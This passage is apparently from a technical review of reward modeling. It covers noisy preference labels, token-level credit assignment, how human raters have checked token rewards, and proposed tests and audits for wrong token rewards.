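As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and sorted them into groups of 500 by strength. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels for 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of the group closest to zero and 16.4% of the weakest. They then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data:

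| Pairs, from weakest to strongest | Result of training on them alone |
|---|---|
| Bottom 20% | Worse than chance |
| Next 20% | About 50% accuracy, the same as chance |
| Remaining 60% | Better than chance |

The strongest tenth wasn't the best training data, because the model soon overfitted it.

The simplest remedy was to flip the labels of the pairs with the lowest strength. After flipping, the bottom 20% trained a reward model about as well as normal data did. A less drastic remedy replaces each label with a probability. A pair with a strength of −2 gets σ(−2), or 0.12, so the new model learns to give the labelled winner only a 12% chance of being preferred.

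With Llama-2-7B, ordinary reward-model training reached its best accuracy after about 4,500 steps and then declined as the model fitted the noise. Both remedies prevented most of the decline. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with one from ordinary RLHF on 100 prompts of each kind:

| Remedy | Harmful requests, won / lost | Requests for help, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
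| Flipped labels | 66% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 53% / 42% |
| Probabilities as labels | 69% / 7% | 24% / 16% | 64% / 28% |

The gains were largest for harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the data on harmful prompts may be noisier. Using probabilities as labels also improved summaries considerably, but neither remedy did much for requests for help.

These results are hard to reconcile with Wu's, where reversing the closest 30% of pairs in the same dataset nearly destroyed the signal. Most likely, the two studies reversed different pairs. Wang and colleagues flipped pairs with clearly negative preference strengths, whereas Wu describes the reversed pairs as ambiguous, and their labels may reflect a weak but real preference. If so, the remedy depends on a good estimate of where preference strength is zero.

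Preference strength can only flag labels that conflict with the rest of the data, because the ten models used to measure it learn from the same labels they are meant to check. If most raters had preferred the wrong date, the models would mark the few correct labels for flipping. They could also mark labels that reflect a minority opinion. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual reasoning steps, combining the initial labels with the model's confidence to correct them during training. This raised the F1 score for finding correct and incorrect steps by up to 27 points, but the method has the same limitation.

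### Weighting the tokens within a pair

Flipping a label reverses the training signal for all the tokens in the pair, including those that were fine before. Liu and colleagues instead keep the label and change how much each token counts. They use two versions of the language model, one that leans towards preferred responses and one that leans towards rejected ones. Each token gets the weight

weight in a preferred response = exp(s)

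weight in a rejected response = exp(−s)

where s is log(probability in the first model / probability in the second), limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. Suppose the first model gives "1918" a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5. The log ratio is −1.6, so s is −0.5, and the year counts 1.65 times as much as a neutral word in the rejected answer. If the first model finds "Shelley" twice as probable as the second does, the name counts only half as much. Weights are always positive, so a good word in a rejected response still gets pushed down, only less.

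The two models can come from opposite prompts, from training one to imitate preferred responses and the other to imitate rejected ones, or from running DPO once normally and once with all the labels reversed. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on a safety dataset and had another model, Llama-Guard, judge its answers to harmful requests. They repeated some runs with the labels swapped in 20% of the pairs.

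| Training | Safe responses | Safe responses with 20% of pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 65.2% |
| Weights from opposite prompts | 75.9% | not tested |
| Weights from imitation | 89.6% | 84.7% |
| Weights from normal and reversed DPO | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| Equal weights | 74.9% | not tested |
| Random weights | 21% | not tested |

The weighted method needs about three times as much computation, but three rounds of DPO reached only 79.8%. Swapping pairs lowered DPO's score by 9.2 points and the best weighted version's by 3.5. The last row may exaggerate the harm from misplaced weights. Liu and colleagues say that the random weights were numbers between the two limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If those numbers went straight into the loss, about a quarter of them were negative, and training pushed those tokens in the wrong direction, which the method's own weights never do.

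The estimated weights also had a systematic error. In long responses, they tended to rise with a token's position, whatever the token was. Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by 0.995 for every token before it, which raised the proportion of safe responses from 96.7% to 97.9%. The combined factor falls to 0.37 by the 200th token, so it corrects the average drift but also reduces the weight of a serious mistake that comes late.

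A newer method avoids the two extra models. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, rank every token in a training batch by the probability the policy gives it. They then compare the tokens at the same position in the two responses:

weight = 1.5 × exp(−0.3 × (rank of rejected token − rank of preferred token))

Ranks run from 0 to 1, so the weights lie between about 1.1 and 2.0. If the policy gives the rejected token a much higher probability than the preferred one, the method treats this as a sign of a wrong label and trains less on that position. But the same gap can come from an error in the policy. If the policy gives a high probability to 1918 as the year *Frankenstein* was published, a correct label gets less weight at the date, where the policy has most to learn.

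The method still did well when Zhu and colleagues flipped labels in the dialogue dataset. With 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped at random, 56%, 55% and 53% of its responses were safe, compared with 45%, 42% and 38% for DPO. When the noise at the 40% level fell more often on close pairs, the method dropped from 53% to 49%, and Dr.DPO, which weights whole pairs, dropped from 48% to 44%. DPO stayed at 38%. Errors that depend on the content were again harder to handle, although the difference was far smaller than in Wu's experiment.

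### Experiments with misplaced token credit

Those experiments added noise only to the pair labels. Nguyen and colleagues did the same, swapping 10% of pairs when training their token-level preference method, and found that its results dropped but stayed competitive. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 corrupt the credit of individual tokens, and most of those shuffle existing credit instead of flipping a known proportion of labels. The clearest example in the preference setting is the shuffled version of DATC described earlier, which lost all of DATC's advantage over GRPO.

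*Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a method that reduces the credit of tokens whose probabilities shift when the question changes but its answer stays the same. On competition math problems, a small Qwen model averaged 17.7% with this method and 12.6% with plain GRPO. Shuffling the corrections among the tokens in each response gave 13.7%, so about four-fifths of the gain depended on applying them to the right tokens. Another version used changes to the question that did alter its answer, so the corrections tended to fall on tokens whose probabilities should have shifted. That version scored 11.7%, below both the shuffled version and GRPO. The gaps between these three scores are small, but their order is what one would expect if systematic errors do more harm than random ones.

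The other study suggests that bad labels don't explain every failure. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, estimated the value of each segment of a solution by sampling continuations before and after it. The resulting training update had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy, where 1 means the same direction. Shuffling the credit reduced the similarity to about 0, so the original credit was in the right places. Yet adding it to GRPO with a low weight made no meaningful difference to accuracy after equal numbers of updates, and adding it with a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. The policy moved about 30 times as far from its starting point in the high-weight runs as in the low-weight runs, which suggests that it over-optimised a reward that pointed in the right direction.

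A better test of token labels would use the kinds of mistakes labellers actually make. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its benchmark includes several noisy versions of the training labels, three of which simulate human or random error at a rate of 15%. The first flips labels at random, the second replaces some of the final labels with ones from annotators who disagreed, and the third adopts every dissenting label from one or more annotators, as if they had been poorly trained. Doing the same for token rewards would require several people to label the same tokens.

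## What human raters have checked

Li and colleagues made the most direct attempt to have people check token rewards. They acknowledge that the rewards from their method, RED, have no ground truth to compare them with, and that responses can run past 1,000 tokens, too many for a person to label one by one. Instead, they gave 20 people ten responses each, with RED's reward for every token, and asked whether the rewards were reasonable. People said yes in 97% of the 200 judgments, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that RED is effective.

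### RED's questionnaire

According to the instructions in the paper's appendix, participants had to decide whether RED's rewards matched the "significance" of each response, and to ignore all but its most important words. They could answer only "Reasonable" or "Not Reasonable".

This wording makes approval easy. "Significance" could mean how much a word matters or how good it is. The earlier reversed attribution gives "1818" a reward of −5, so a participant who looks only at the size of the rewards would see the year stand out, as it should. The restriction to important words also excludes the most doubtful rewards, such as the puzzling −0.3 that RED gives "in" when scoring the wrong *Frankenstein* answer. The name's +0.8 and the year's −1.6 would still count, and most people would accept those.

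Li and colleagues don't mention showing participants deliberately wrong attributions or rewards from a competing method. They had wrong attributions available, because in another experiment they added random noise to RED's rewards. Their separate questionnaire about finished responses was better designed, because it showed answers from three models side by side and included a "hard to decide" option.

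Without wrong attributions, the 97% can't be interpreted. Let q be the proportion of attributions that are correct, s the rate at which people accept correct ones, and f the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Then

acceptance rate = q × s + (1 − q) × f

q = (acceptance rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose people accept 99% of correct attributions and 95% of wrong ones. An acceptance rate of 97% is exactly halfway between the two, so only half of the attributions are correct. The table keeps s at 99% and varies f:

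| Wrong attributions that people accept | Correct attributions, given 97% acceptance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 97% | 0% |

An f of 95% is plausible when the form asks only whether the main words have sensible rewards. The "year only" and "name and year" assignments would probably both pass, although they give the author's name different rewards.

The small sample adds uncertainty. Even if all 200 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 94% to 99%. If f is 95%, that range is consistent with anything from no correct attributions to about 90% correct. The paper also doesn't report whether all participants saw the same ten responses, in which case the result would describe only ten attributions.

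### Unfinished summaries

RED's token rewards are differences between prefix scores, so another way to check them is to check the prefix scores. Rashid and colleagues did this for a reward model trained only on complete responses. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts and cut three quarters of the pairs short, at three different lengths. Two people picked the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete, or marked a tie. The researchers removed the ties and compared the remaining choices with the reward model's ranking.

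| Proportion of each summary shown | Pairs | Agreement with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 50% |
| 50% | 10 | 43% |
| 75% | 10 | 50% |
| 100% | 10 | 80% |

For unfinished summaries, the reward model did no better than chance. This would be expected if its prefix scores were arbitrary, but each figure is based on at most ten pairs. With two people and ten pairs, 43% must be either 3 out of 7 or 6 out of 14, so ties must have removed 30% of the verdicts at that length. If the 80% is 8 out of 10, its 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97%. For 5 out of 10, the interval is 19% to 81%. These intervals overlap, so the true rates could be the same at every length.

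Low agreement could also come from the human participants. Rashid and colleagues say that partial responses are hard to compare. If the two participants were guessing, even perfect prefix scores would match their choices only half the time. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed with each other, which would help to separate these explanations.

A larger version of this experiment would not test token rewards directly, because it compares two different summaries cut at the same percentage of their length, while a token reward compares a text with the same text plus one more token. As with steering, the rankings wouldn't show whether a constant had been added to every score at one length.

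### GPT-4 as a stand-in for people

*TLCR* used GPT-4's labels as a substitute for human preferences on individual tokens, because human labels at that level were too hard to obtain. Its discriminator correctly predicted 81.4% of GPT-4's labels for held-out responses.

Even as a measure of agreement with GPT-4, this figure is hard to interpret. GPT-4 had instructions to change as little as possible, so most tokens are probably neutral, though the paper doesn't give the proportion. If 80% were neutral, and the accuracy counts neutral tokens, a discriminator that called every token neutral would score 80%.

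It is also unclear how often people would agree with GPT-4's token labels. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for whole responses in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models. They had GPT-4 score responses and asked three people to compare sampled pairs. GPT-4 and the people agreed on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

If GPT-4's token labels also matched people's 75.4% of the time, and every token were either good or bad, the discriminator could agree with people on anywhere from 57% to 94% of tokens. Agreement would be high if the discriminator and people disagreed with GPT-4 on the same tokens, and low if they disagreed with it on different ones. GPT-4 may match people more often than this in TLCR, where it is given the rater's preferred response, but its task is also harder because it has to infer why the rater preferred it.

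TLCR's developers recruited five human annotators, who chose the best of four complete responses to each of 100 prompts. TLCR's responses got 45.23% of the votes, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This is good evidence that TLCR trains a better model than the three alternatives, but the annotators did not judge token rewards.

### Agreement on whole responses

People also disagree about whole responses, and published agreement figures can hide how much. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses and said whether one was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighting makes large disagreements count for more than small ones.

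The raw judgements had a kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Excluding pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. Kappa rose because the researchers removed judgements and pairs on which the annotators disagreed, not because the annotators became more consistent.

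Filtering is reasonable when preparing training data, but the resulting 0.878 doesn't measure how often two people agree about an ordinary pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs judged by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Its kappa of 0.890 was also calculated after filtering, so the same caution applies.

Scoring one response at a time gives similar results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated answers to questions about Korean culture from 1 to 5, using a reference answer and a scoring guide. Two annotators' scores were within one point of each other in 83.85% of cases, compared with 52% if scores were picked at random. They differed by more than two points in 8.36% of cases. Hired annotators took an average of 150 seconds per rating.

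Raters can disagree about a whole response while agreeing about its parts. Two raters can agree that an answer names the right author, gives the wrong date and is pleasant to read, yet choose differently because one cares more about dates. Asking about each part separately could therefore produce more agreement.

### Written reasons

An easy way to learn which parts of a response mattered to raters is to ask them why they chose it. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* wrote a justification for each preference, and the researchers tested whether these justifications help a model predict which response people prefer. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-70B to write a justification and then a verdict, and another to give only the verdict. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the version that wrote justifications scored 88.1% and the other scored 90.0%.

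So the reasons did not improve the choices, perhaps because learning to write them distracted from learning to choose. They could still help with credit assignment, which RewardBench doesn't measure. If a rater writes that the date is wrong, the error is clearly "1918". The rater's reason could also confirm or contradict the explanation GPT-4 generates when it edits a rejected response for TLCR.

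A rater's reason doesn't have to point to particular words, though. *HelpSteer3-Preference* limits reasons to one or two sentences, while the responses average about 1,700 characters. A complaint about missing information has no single location, and neither does one about verbosity, because cutting any of several sentences might satisfy the rater. To turn such a reason into token rewards, someone other than the rater would have to decide where to put the penalty.

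### Marked passages

Raters can also mark good or bad passages themselves. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to find errors in a model's answers to factual questions, using reference passages. The workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and incorrect or unverifiable facts. They noted missing information for the answer as a whole.

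Two workers independently marked 300 of the answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreement was reasonably high on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and on whether part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons, was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on these larger units. Workers also agreed more about each type of error than about which of two answers was better, which the researchers attribute to the error types having more concrete definitions.

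Because the marked units are larger than tokens, the marks give limited information about individual tokens. "Mary Shelley wrote it in 1918" is a single sentence, so a factual-error label covers the right name as well as the wrong year. During training, the penalty goes to the last token of the sentence. Even so, the resulting model made fewer errors of all three types than one trained on preferences.

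Workers spent about six minutes per question, whether they were marking and correcting errors in one answer or comparing four answers with one another. Marking therefore took more time per answer, but it also produced more information.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment that asked raters for opinions as well as errors. Four annotators read pairs of long responses based on a source document, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked boxes to explain why, and chose the better response. All four annotated the same 100 items. Agreement on the better response was 0.47 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, but agreement on the exact passages and the reasons was negligible.

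CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the annotators actively disagreed. Nobody asked them to mark every strength and weakness, so one annotator might well endorse a mark that another made. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by showing annotators each other's marks. Unmarked words are also hard to interpret for this reason. The annotator might have approved of a word, overlooked it or thought it not worth mentioning, so giving it a reward of zero would be a guess.

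The marks were also long and mostly negative. The annotators' 1,448 marks covered about 115,000 words, or about 79 words each. They marked nine times as many disliked passages as liked ones. Such data could help a method locate bad paragraphs, but would seldom show which words deserve a positive reward.

Collecting the marks added little time. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for choosing the better response alone. The extra 36 seconds were enough for about ten marks, presumably because the annotators had to read both responses closely anyway. Labelling every token in a 1,000-token response would take almost 17 minutes at one second per token.

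Imprecise marks can still improve training. CH-Wang and colleagues had the original model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, then trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In comparisons by human judges, the resulting model had an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634, while a model trained on ordinary preference pairs had 1465. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, so it's fairly clear that the first model did better, but not by how much. As with RED's noisy rewards, better output doesn't prove that the feedback identified the right words. The model could also edit text outside the marked passage.

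### What a rater can judge by reading

A person reading only the text can judge just one of the three meanings of credit, the ordinary reader's verdict on whether a word is good, bad or neither in context. Even then, some verdicts require checking facts, and judging a word such as "Wollstonecraft" may require reading what follows. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that people can give these verdicts fairly consistently for sentences and parts of sentences when the types of error are well defined. There is much less evidence for single tokens, and where tastes differ, even careful rating will not produce a single correct label.

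A token's influence on the reward model's score depends on how the model works, so measuring it requires running the model on the altered text. A reader might guess that the score would fall without "Shelley", but couldn't know whether it would fall by 0.5 or 1.5, or how the change would depend on what replaced the word.

A reader may object to an attribution because it accurately describes a flawed reward model. If the reward model had learned to prefer the wrong year, 1918, a sensible participant in Li and colleagues' study would reject an accurate account of its scores and accept one that penalised 1918. Without access to the reward model, participants can't tell whether a strange reward comes from the attribution method or from the model.

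Judging a token's advantage also requires access to the policy, because the advantage changes as the policy learns, even if the text stays the same. The raters who compared unfinished summaries for Rashid and colleagues faced a related problem. To say which opening was more promising, they had to imagine how each would continue, and the continuations they imagined may have been much better or worse than the policy's. A researcher could show raters continuations sampled from the policy, but the raters would then be judging finished responses again, and the researcher would have to calculate the token's advantage from their scores.

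## Tests that can expose a wrong token reward

A test can expose a wrong token reward only if the reward predicts something that could turn out false. What it predicts depends on whether it stands for influence, advantage or a reader's judgement:

| Meaning of the reward | Test | Result that would reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the reward model's score | Replace the token with a plausible alternative and rescore the response | The score changes by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction |
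| Advantage | Have the policy finish the text many times from just before and just after the token | The average final score changes differently from the reward |
| A reader's judgement | Insert a known error, or mix real attributions with shuffled ones | The error gets no penalty, or raters can't pick out the real attribution |

### Replacing a token and rescoring

Suppose a program changes "1818" to "1918" in the correct *Frankenstein* answer, and the score falls from 2 to −1, a drop of 3. The influences in the earlier example, +0.8 for the right year and −2.2 for the wrong one, predict a drop of exactly 3. The attention shares, +0.90 and −0.45, predict a drop of only 1.35. The squared gap between the predicted and actual changes is 0 for the influences and about 2.7 for the attention shares. Averaging this squared gap over many replacements gives a measure called infidelity, one of four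 that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses to evaluate attribution methods.

The replacement text has to be plausible. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a model's predictions on altered text may not reflect how it processes the original sentence. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) require every altered response to be well formed, which they say rules out replacing tokens at random. In their method, GPT-4o finds the words relevant to a quality such as correctness or verbosity and rewrites the response around those words. They then check whether the reward model's preference flips. For testing a token reward, the change in score is more useful than a flip, because a preferred response could fall from 2 to −0.9 and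 still score higher than a rival at −1.

Fluent rewrites can change more than intended. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by testing whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward model score. They expected no effect. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to change how it started. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the opening vowel had lowered it. To correct for this, they had the rewrite rewritten to restore the vowel, then compared the two rewritten versions. Both scored −5.6, and across the dataset the estimated effect stayed near zero however many typos they added. The correction assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to that of the intended change.

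A program that swaps one year for another doesn't need this correction, but some replacements require other edits. For example, changing "iron" to "aluminium" required rewriting a later sentence. The vowel question is also a good model for a control, because a test of token rewards should include some changes that ought to make no difference.

A two-way version of the test has exposed many plausible explanations as wrong or incomplete. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain why a reward model preferred one response to another. They added the feature it named to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. With three different reward models, only 35–38% of the explanations changed both scores in the expected direction. An explainer trained on the results of such tests reached 38–48%. Some failures may come from poor rewrites rather than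 poor explanations, but the low pass rate is still a reason to test labels like TLCR's, which also depend on a language model's explanation, though of a person's choice rather than a reward model's.

The result also depends on which replacement is used. Swapping "1818" for "1918" could lower the score by 3, while swapping it for "1820" could lower it by much less. Zhang makes the general point that each reference action defines a different quantity, so a tester should choose the replacements before seeing the results.

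### Sampling continuations

A researcher can measure the advantage of "1818" by having the policy finish the response many times from "Mary Shelley wrote it in" and many times from the same text with "1818" added, then comparing the average scores. *VinePPO* (2024) used sampled continuations to estimate values during training and found that these estimates were unbiased against the ground truth, while the values learned by an ordinary critic were biased.

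Sampled estimates are noisy. In the example, eight continuations from before the year give an advantage of 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.49, so the true advantage could still be zero. A hundred continuations reduce the standard error to 0.14. The advantage of "in" is only −0.1, and distinguishing that from zero would take about 1,400 continuations on each side of the token. Sampling that many is feasible for a few selected tokens but not for every token in a long response.

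Feeding a prefix back into a model is another source of noise. Zhang notes that this is not the same as resuming the original computation, and recommends repeating nominally identical runs to see how much the results vary. Errors in the reward model also carry over into the estimate.

In-context value learning, developed by Manvi and colleagues, replaces most of this sampling with a better critic. Before estimating the value of an unfinished solution, the critic reads other attempts at the same problem, each with its final reward. These attempts indicate what counts as a correct answer and how the policy tends to reason.

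Manvi and colleagues checked the critic against sampled continuations. They took 16 solutions to mathematics problems, picked nine evenly spaced positions in each, and had the policy continue eight times from every position. The proportion of correct answers served as the true value. The table gives the critic's squared error:

| Position in the solution | Without other attempts | With other attempts |
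|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The improvement is large. In the middle third, the ordinary critic did worse than always guessing 0.5, which would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The "true" values are also noisy because each is an average of eight right-or-wrong results, and this noise can add as much as 0.03 to the squared error.

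However, this tests values, whereas a token's advantage is the difference between two neighbouring values. In a 9,000-token solution, the nine positions would be about 1,000 tokens apart, so a critic could be accurate at all of them and still credit the wrong token in between. Manvi and colleagues also show four solutions in which the value changes at a recognisable event, such as an arithmetic slip or a self-correction, but these are examples rather than a measurement. Sampling continuations from just before and just after individual tokens would test the advantages directly.

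Their paper also illustrates why a low training loss cannot replace such a test. One critic was given the solution it was judging and that solution's reward. It reached a training loss of zero by copying the final reward to every position, and its estimates had zero correlation with those of the in-context critic.

### Known errors and shuffled attributions

The simplest test that relies on a reader's judgement is to put an error into a correct response and see whether the penalty lands on it, as in the salary example from 2024. A stronger version would use hundreds of insertions instead of three and report how often the method missed. It would also need harmless changes as controls. If replacing "wrote" with "penned" draws as large a penalty as replacing "1818" with "1918", the method is detecting unusual words rather than errors.

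Some tasks supply known locations without any inserted errors. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained models to follow instructions that a program can check, such as ending with a given phrase. Their method has the policy reread its own response with and without one instruction in the prompt, and gives more credit to tokens whose predicted probabilities change most. The program reads a known part of the response, so the researchers could measure how much of the credit fell there. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on instructions it had followed:

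| Instruction | Credit on the part the program reads | That part's share of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | 39.6% | 4.4% |
| Put the response in quotation marks | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| Use bullet points | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| All instructions | 27.6% | 10.1% |

The method clearly did better than an even spread, except on bullet points, where nearly the whole response was relevant. When the model had broken an instruction, the credit moved to where the missing text should have been, such as the first token of a response that lacked the required quotation marks. This partly addresses the problem of penalising an omission. The test checks only the location of the credit, not whether its sign is correct, and few preferences have such a clear location.

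When no program can determine the answer, people can compare attributions. Each rater sees the same response twice, once with its real token rewards and once with those rewards shuffled among the tokens, and picks the version that better marks what is good and bad. Neither the rater nor the person running the session knows which version is real. Raters who can't see any difference will pick the real one about half the time, so the result has a clear baseline, unlike the 97% approval in RED's questionnaire.

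If shuffling moves large rewards onto commas, raters can spot the fake without judging the content. Swapping rewards only between similar words, such as two nouns, makes the test harder and more informative. Reversing every reward's sign would show whether raters notice the signs as well as the locations.

Such a test can be small. If raters would pick the real attribution 60% of the time, about 153 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a difference from guessing, using a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. If they would pick it 75% of the time, 23 are enough. RED's questionnaire collected 200 judgements. A good result would show that the real attribution is better than a random arrangement, but not that most of its rewards are right.

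### The concept-swap test

A related test needs no raters. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) aims to produce statements that people with different opinions could accept. It represents each person by a language model prompted with that person's views and uses the model's token probabilities as token rewards. This works only if a person's views affect the rewards of the relevant words.

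To check, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a short user profile, such as "morning", and compared it with the same model given an empty profile. They then scored two nearly identical texts, one saying that the user would have spaghetti and the other pancakes. For each token, the calculation is

L = log(probability with the profile / probability with the empty profile)

D = |L in the first text − L in the second text|

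Suppose the morning profile lowers the probability of "spaghetti" from 0.10 to 0.02 and raises that of "pancakes" from 0.05 to 0.30. L is then −1.61 for the first and +1.79 for the second, so D is 3.40. Blair and Larson converted each D to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for the text:

| Profile | Swapped words | Z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | spaghetti / pancakes | 4.26 |
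| Vegetarian | chicken / tofu | 2.69 |
| Lives in a cold climate | beach / mountains | 1.78 |
| Lives in a cold climate | surf / ski | 3.31 |
| Favours stricter gun laws | less / more | 2.09 |

The largest changes fell on the swapped words, as they should. But this is partly automatic because the model processes text from left to right, so every token before the first swap has the same probability in both texts and a D of exactly zero. Only the tokens after it could have shown the change spreading to irrelevant words. The Z-scores also depend on the length of the text. In a text of about 25 tokens, no Z-score can exceed 4.9, so the score of 4.26 means that nearly all the change was at the meal.

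The test also doesn't measure the direction of the change, because D is an absolute value. If the profile had made "spaghetti" more likely and "pancakes" less likely by the same amounts, D would still be 3.40, so the test can't detect a reward with the wrong sign. It also doesn't involve a reward model trained on preferences, or people judging the token scores. In the paper, 42 people rated whole statements, and their ratings had a fairly low correlation with the model's probabilities. The test would be much better if it kept the sign of the change and checked it against a rater's verdict.

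### Do better training results validate an attribution?

Researchers usually support a token reward by showing that it trains a better model. The best reason to accept this evidence comes from experiments that change only where the credit goes. Zhai and colleagues' method scored 73.2% on questions that require writing database queries, compared with 71.6% when each reward was spread evenly over the response and 71.0% when the same token weights were shuffled within each response. The shuffled version of DATC also lost its advantage. The original placement must therefore contain some information that helps training.

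Manvi and colleagues provide a different kind of support. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how far it relies on the final reward and how far on the critic. At 0 it uses only the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next, so nothing corrects a critic that is wrong. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the two critics in the error table above produced these results:

| Critic | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
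|---|---|---|
| Without other attempts | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| With other attempts | 16.6% | 29.3% |

Group Relative Policy Optimization reached 19.0%. The more accurate critic helped a great deal when training depended on its token-level estimates but not when training mostly ignored them, as one would expect if the estimates were good. The experiment used one model with 1.7 billion parameters, right-or-wrong rewards and a critic that stayed fixed during training.

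Many wrong token rewards can still improve training. Attributions as different as "year only" and "reversed" have the same best policy, and an inaccurate potential can still speed up learning. RED still outperformed ordinary PPO with large random errors added to its token rewards.

P2T is a clearer case, because there the less faithful rewards trained the better model. In the version updated in October 2026, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* divides a step's reward in proportion to the absolute size of each token's influence, instead of using the softmax described earlier. Suppose the wrong *Frankenstein* answer is a step with a reward of −1, and only three of its tokens have any influence:

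| Token | Influence | Reward from absolute size | Reward with the sign kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shelley" | +1.5 | −1.20 | −0.80 |
| "in" | +0.1 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| "1918" | −2.2 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

The version that uses absolute size penalizes the correct name more than the harmless preposition. Keeping the sign fixes this, but that version trained worse. The paper suggests this may be because the positive and negative terms are out of balance within a step. Choosing between the two versions by training results would therefore favor the one that misjudges "Shelley". Well-placed credit can also fail to help, as in the 2026 experiment, where it brought no meaningful gain in accuracy.

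Training results are also too insensitive to reveal a moderate error rate. Shuffling all of Zhai and colleagues' weights lowered performance by 2.1 percentage points. If the effect were proportional, shuffling a tenth of them would lower performance by about 0.2 points. A developer would probably not notice, because that is roughly the standard deviation between repeated runs of their method (0.19). A training gain is good evidence that a set of token rewards is useful to a particular training method, but weak evidence about any one of them.

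### An illustrative audit of 1,000-token responses

Finding out how many rewards are wrong requires checking a sample. The following illustrative calculation uses assumed error rates and timings.

The tester divides each response into 100 spans of about ten tokens, adjusted to fit phrases, and highlights ten at random. A rater reads the whole response and judges whether each highlighted span makes it better, worse or neither, or whether the answer depends on the reader's taste. Raters don't see the rewards, so their verdicts can't be influenced by them. A program then compares each verdict with the span's total reward, treating totals near zero as neutral, and counts the spans that depend on taste separately.

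Raters make mistakes, so some verdicts will contradict correct rewards. The expected rate of disagreement is

disagreement = e × s + (1 − e) × f

where e is the proportion of spans with a wrong reward, s is how often a rater contradicts a wrong reward, and f is how often a rater contradicts a correct one. Take s as 80% and f as 10%. If no rewards are wrong, raters disagree with 10% of them. If 5% are wrong, they disagree with 13.5%. The audit has to detect that small difference.

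To do so, it needs a good estimate of f. This comes from control spans, whose correct verdicts experts have settled in advance. Some controls should contain inserted errors, to measure how often raters miss a fault. The table shows how many audited spans are necessary:

| Spans with a wrong reward | Raters never err | Raters err, and f is known | Raters err, and an equal number of controls measures f |
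|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 38 | 88 |
| 10% | 29 | 134 | 294 |
| 5% | 59 | about 500 | about 1,050 |
| 1% | 299 | about 11,600 | about 23,400 |

The column for perfect raters gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong reward. The other two columns give an 80% chance of detecting the excess disagreement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of spans needed depends heavily on rater accuracy. If f were 20% instead of 10%, detecting a 5% error rate would take about 2,300 audited spans and as many controls.

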